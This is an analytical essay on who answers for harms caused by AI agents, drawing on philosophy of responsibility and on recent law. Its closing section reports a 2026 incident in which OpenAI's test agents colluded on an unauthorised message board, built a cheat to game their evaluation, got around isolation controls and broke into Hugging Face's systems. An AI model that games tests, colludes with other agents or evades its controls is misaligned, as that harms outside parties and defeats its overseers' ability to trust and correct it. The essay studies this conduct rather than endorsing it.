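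A firm that plans to run Astra in its own software may not get either of ARC Prize's scores. If its harness discards the model's reasoning between steps, the 99.9% score could be badly misleading, and the firm would do better to test the model in that harness on the work it needs done.

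## Who answers for a supported system

The stranger attacked in Tuesday's post wants someone to answer for it. The operator might reply that nobody could have predicted that particular post, and the agent may not be the kind of thing that can bear blame. If those two points excused everyone, there would be a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is responsible.

### Machines that nobody can predict

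In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer passes control to the user by specifying how a product will behave. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

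A machine that keeps learning after the sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering wouldn't remove such errors either, since the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for that wait. (A footnote allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it may be the one that matters most to the executive.)

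Matthias's argument applies only partly to AI agents. He contrasts neural networks, whose knowledge nobody can read directly, with older programs, whose explicit rules people can inspect and correct. An agent built on a language model has opaque weights, but its persona file and memory are plain text. An operator who says that the agent changed unpredictably over several weeks may not have read the files where the changes occurred.

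Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes a harder case, in which an autonomous military aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and it may have learned things they never taught it. The commander's orders influenced but didn't determine its choice of target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because punishment requires suffering of a kind we take seriously. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

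Sparrow assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. The comparison with child soldiers seems to count against this, since most people would blame a commander who sent children to fight, probably more than one who sent adults. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for using children but not for each killing. That distinction is fair, but it still leaves the commander with a great deal to answer for.

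### Answering for what nobody foresaw

Nyholm (2017) points out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that unpredictability doesn't normally excuse anyone. Someone who chooses to use dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising program is responsible for the harm it does, even though they can't predict it. Nyholm thinks there could be a responsibility gap only if the machine acted independently, and that self-driving cars and military robots generally don't.

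Nyholm compares machines that work with people to a child who rakes leaves on a parent's instructions while the parent watches. The child does most of the raking, but the two are working together because the parent set the goal and can step in. If an adult gets an armed child to help rob a bank, we hold the adult responsible. Nyholm sees people as the managing partners in a similar collaboration with machines, so the hard question is which people are most responsible.

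Two crashes in 2016 show why it can be hard to decide who answers for a supported system. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, the company accepted some responsibility. After a fatal crash involving a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks Tesla's answer suits a car that a driver is supervising, while Google's suits one that the company's engineers monitor and update. But Tesla also promised after the crash to improve its sensors, so a driver's supervision doesn't rule out the company sharing responsibility.

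Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands broadly how it works. For the agent on the discussion site, the answer to the first four questions is mainly the operator, and the answer to the last is partly the company that trained the model. He adds that owning a machine or having a particular role can also make someone responsible, even without direct control.

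One objection is that machines can't collaborate in the full sense, because they don't share intentions with people. If so, a machine is more like a tool, but its user would still have to answer for using it. Nyholm accepts that real gaps in responsibility might appear if people lost control of machines and couldn't stop them. Even then, whoever released the machines might have to answer for releasing them.

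People can also agree in advance to answer for a machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give victims someone to hold answerable, but if that person had taken every reasonable precaution, signing the agreement wouldn't make the harm their fault.

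Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead set conditions a system must meet for people to keep "meaningful human control" over it, a phrase from the political debate about autonomous weapons. Their account extends Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent might leave private people alone for a month only because none of them had mocked it. A test would have to include mockery to reveal this.

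The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The MJ Rathbun operator, who by their own account left the agent to choose its own responses, doesn't seem to be such a person.

These conditions are useful for designing systems, but the people behind a system aren't excused when it fails to meet them. If nobody understands an agent well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, its operator has to explain why they ran it anyway. A system that meets the conditions isn't necessarily good either, because it can track somebody's bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and they leave open whose reasons a system should track.

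### What companies can show

A company depends on law and on its members, yet people often hold it responsible for what it does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this practice. They hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

- It faces a choice between options that differ morally.
- It can judge those options, which requires both understanding and access to the evidence.
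- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

List and Pettit argue that a group, and not only its members, can make judgements, because the group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. In a simplified version of one of their examples, three directors have to decide whether to fit a guard to a machine. They agree that they should fit it only if the machine is dangerous and the guard would work.

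| | Is the machine dangerous? | Would the guard work? | Fit the guard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on the two reasons and follows the result, it fits the guard, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. To explain the decision, we have to mention the company's procedure as well as the directors' opinions.

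List and Pettit explain how a company can control what its employees do by comparing the company with a sealed flask of boiling water. A particular molecule cracks the flask, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company's rules can make it almost certain that some employee will cut corners, whoever is on duty. Both the employee and the company can then be responsible.

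The agent on the discussion site clearly meets the first condition, since it can publish the attack or refuse. It meets the third at least in part, because the model's response to the request helps determine whether the attack is published. It is harder to say whether the agent meets the second. It can state reasons against attacking private people, but the harness determines what evidence it has, and on Tuesday that might include a false note. As discussed earlier, a system without consciousness may also be unable to understand moral reasons in the way responsibility requires. This doubt applies less to a company, because its directors and employees understand moral reasons.

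So dependence on outside support doesn't prevent an agent from meeting these conditions, just as it doesn't prevent a company from meeting them. But the comparison doesn't show that the agent does meet them. Companies usually have money, records and an address, which are useful to a victim, while an AI agent normally has only what its operator provides.

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argues that if responsibility for an act lies with whatever carried it out, and a combination of people and things carried it out, then the responsibility belongs to that combination. He calls this combination an extended agency. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, describe health care in similar terms. A robot can act only together with the people who deploy and maintain it, and their work depends on the robot and its infrastructure.

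Hanson's view describes fairly well how Tuesday's post came about, since neither the model nor the operator produced it alone. It also discourages the operator from blaming the software. But the stranger can't ask a combination of an operator, a model and a timer for an apology, and not every part of it has done something wrong. Someone still has to divide the duties among the people in it.

### What the law requires

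Courts and legislatures assign responsibility for AI systems without settling what an AI agent is. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022, after their grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had told Moffatt that they could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

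Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this argument would also have excused the airline for what its employees said. The tribunal interpreted the argument as in effect making the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

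The decision against Air Canada is a narrower precedent than people sometimes suggest. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so it succeeded partly because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't have to decide what would happen if a company had tested its system carefully. As a small-claims decision, it also doesn't bind other courts.

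California has dealt with the separate-entity argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make operators automatically liable, because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. An operator can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is closer to Matthias's point.

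Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, liability depends much more on who maintains a system. The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage from defective products without proof of carelessness. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. But they can't use this defence if the defect comes from something still within their control, such as an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer of Matthias's lift would therefore find it harder to blame changes after the sale.

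Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service also counts as a manufacturer. Rewriting a persona file probably wouldn't make an owner a manufacturer if the maker had designed the file for owners to edit. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

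Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while older products stay under the previous rules. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Neither Moffatt's overpayment nor damage to the stranger's reputation alone would qualify.

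| Rule | Who may have to answer | Does maintenance matter? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The business whose website gave the information | Indirectly, as part of taking reasonable care |
| AB 316 | A developer, modifier or user who is liable on other grounds | Only in that modifying a system brings someone under the rule |
| Directive 2024/2853 | The manufacturer, or someone who substantially modifies the product | Yes, because control over updates can extend liability after the sale |

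Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that legal definitions of AI overlook the prompts, permissions and code that turn a model into an agent. The EU's AI Act, which sets safety duties, distinguishes a provider who develops a system from a deployer who uses it. Osmond and Jego think this distinction breaks down when a deployer takes someone else's model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. This is a good example because the deployer has built much of the agent. But the Act treats some deployers as providers, for instance when they substantially modify a high-risk system, so it handles such cases better than they suggest.

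### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There is good evidence both that the models went rogue and that OpenAI created the conditions for the break-in.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking part in the company's own cybersecurity evaluations. Most of the activity came from an internal-only research model, and the models ran under reduced safeguards. The company says that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It had earlier said that they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). The two statements are compatible if the models pursued a good score by means that defeated the purpose of the test. OpenAI chose the test but did not tell the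 models to cheat on it.

Findings from outside investigators support this reading. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent several days trying to get the scoring program to accept such cheats.

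At least one agent refused to take part. The version of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong includes that agent's reasoning, in which it called another agent's activity malicious. This suggests that the conditions OpenAI set didn't make every agent join in, and that at least one could recognise a reason not to. The refusal doesn't show why that agent behaved differently. It may have read different messages, or it may have responded differently by chance.

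Most of the evidence about OpenAI's part comes from the company itself. OpenAI's technical report (2026) says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which means that the company had a relevant safeguard that wasn't protecting this test. Detection would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several earlier warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company found the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in, and blamed a failure of alignment as much as of security.

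The outside investigators had little chance to check that earlier history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI commissioned their work and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. A later update to OpenAI's first statement (2026) said that the investigators' assessment would also inform the company's own report. A reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms, and called for the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators get. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The narrow dates are a bigger problem than the redactions, because they leave the public relying on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. That account is more believable because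 it embarrasses the company, but it may not be complete.

Osmond and Jego's approach would put nearly all the emphasis on OpenAI. They argue that when an agent reaches data it shouldn't, the cause is a developer's failure to restrict its access, not an agent spontaneously widening its own purpose. That is a useful corrective to talk of rogue machines, but it leaves out that OpenAI had controls meant to isolate the models, and that the models worked to get around them. A full causal explanation has to include both the models' behaviour and the weakness of the controls.

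It is much easier to say who is answerable. OpenAI built the models, chose the safeguards, ran the test and was responsible for monitoring it, so it is the answer to nearly all of Nyholm's questions. There was no separate customer who might have misused the system. OpenAI may not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but after the earlier warnings it would be hard to argue that this kind of behaviour was unforeseeable. If AB 316 governed a claim, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the models had acted autonomously. The EU directive would be little help to Hugging Face because it is a company, not a natural person.

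The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to look further back and ask whether such misbehaviour comes from particular training runs that reinforced it. If OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating, the models' behaviour would be partly a result of conditions the company set. If investigators found no such link, the behaviour would be harder to explain, but OpenAI would still have to answer for running the test.
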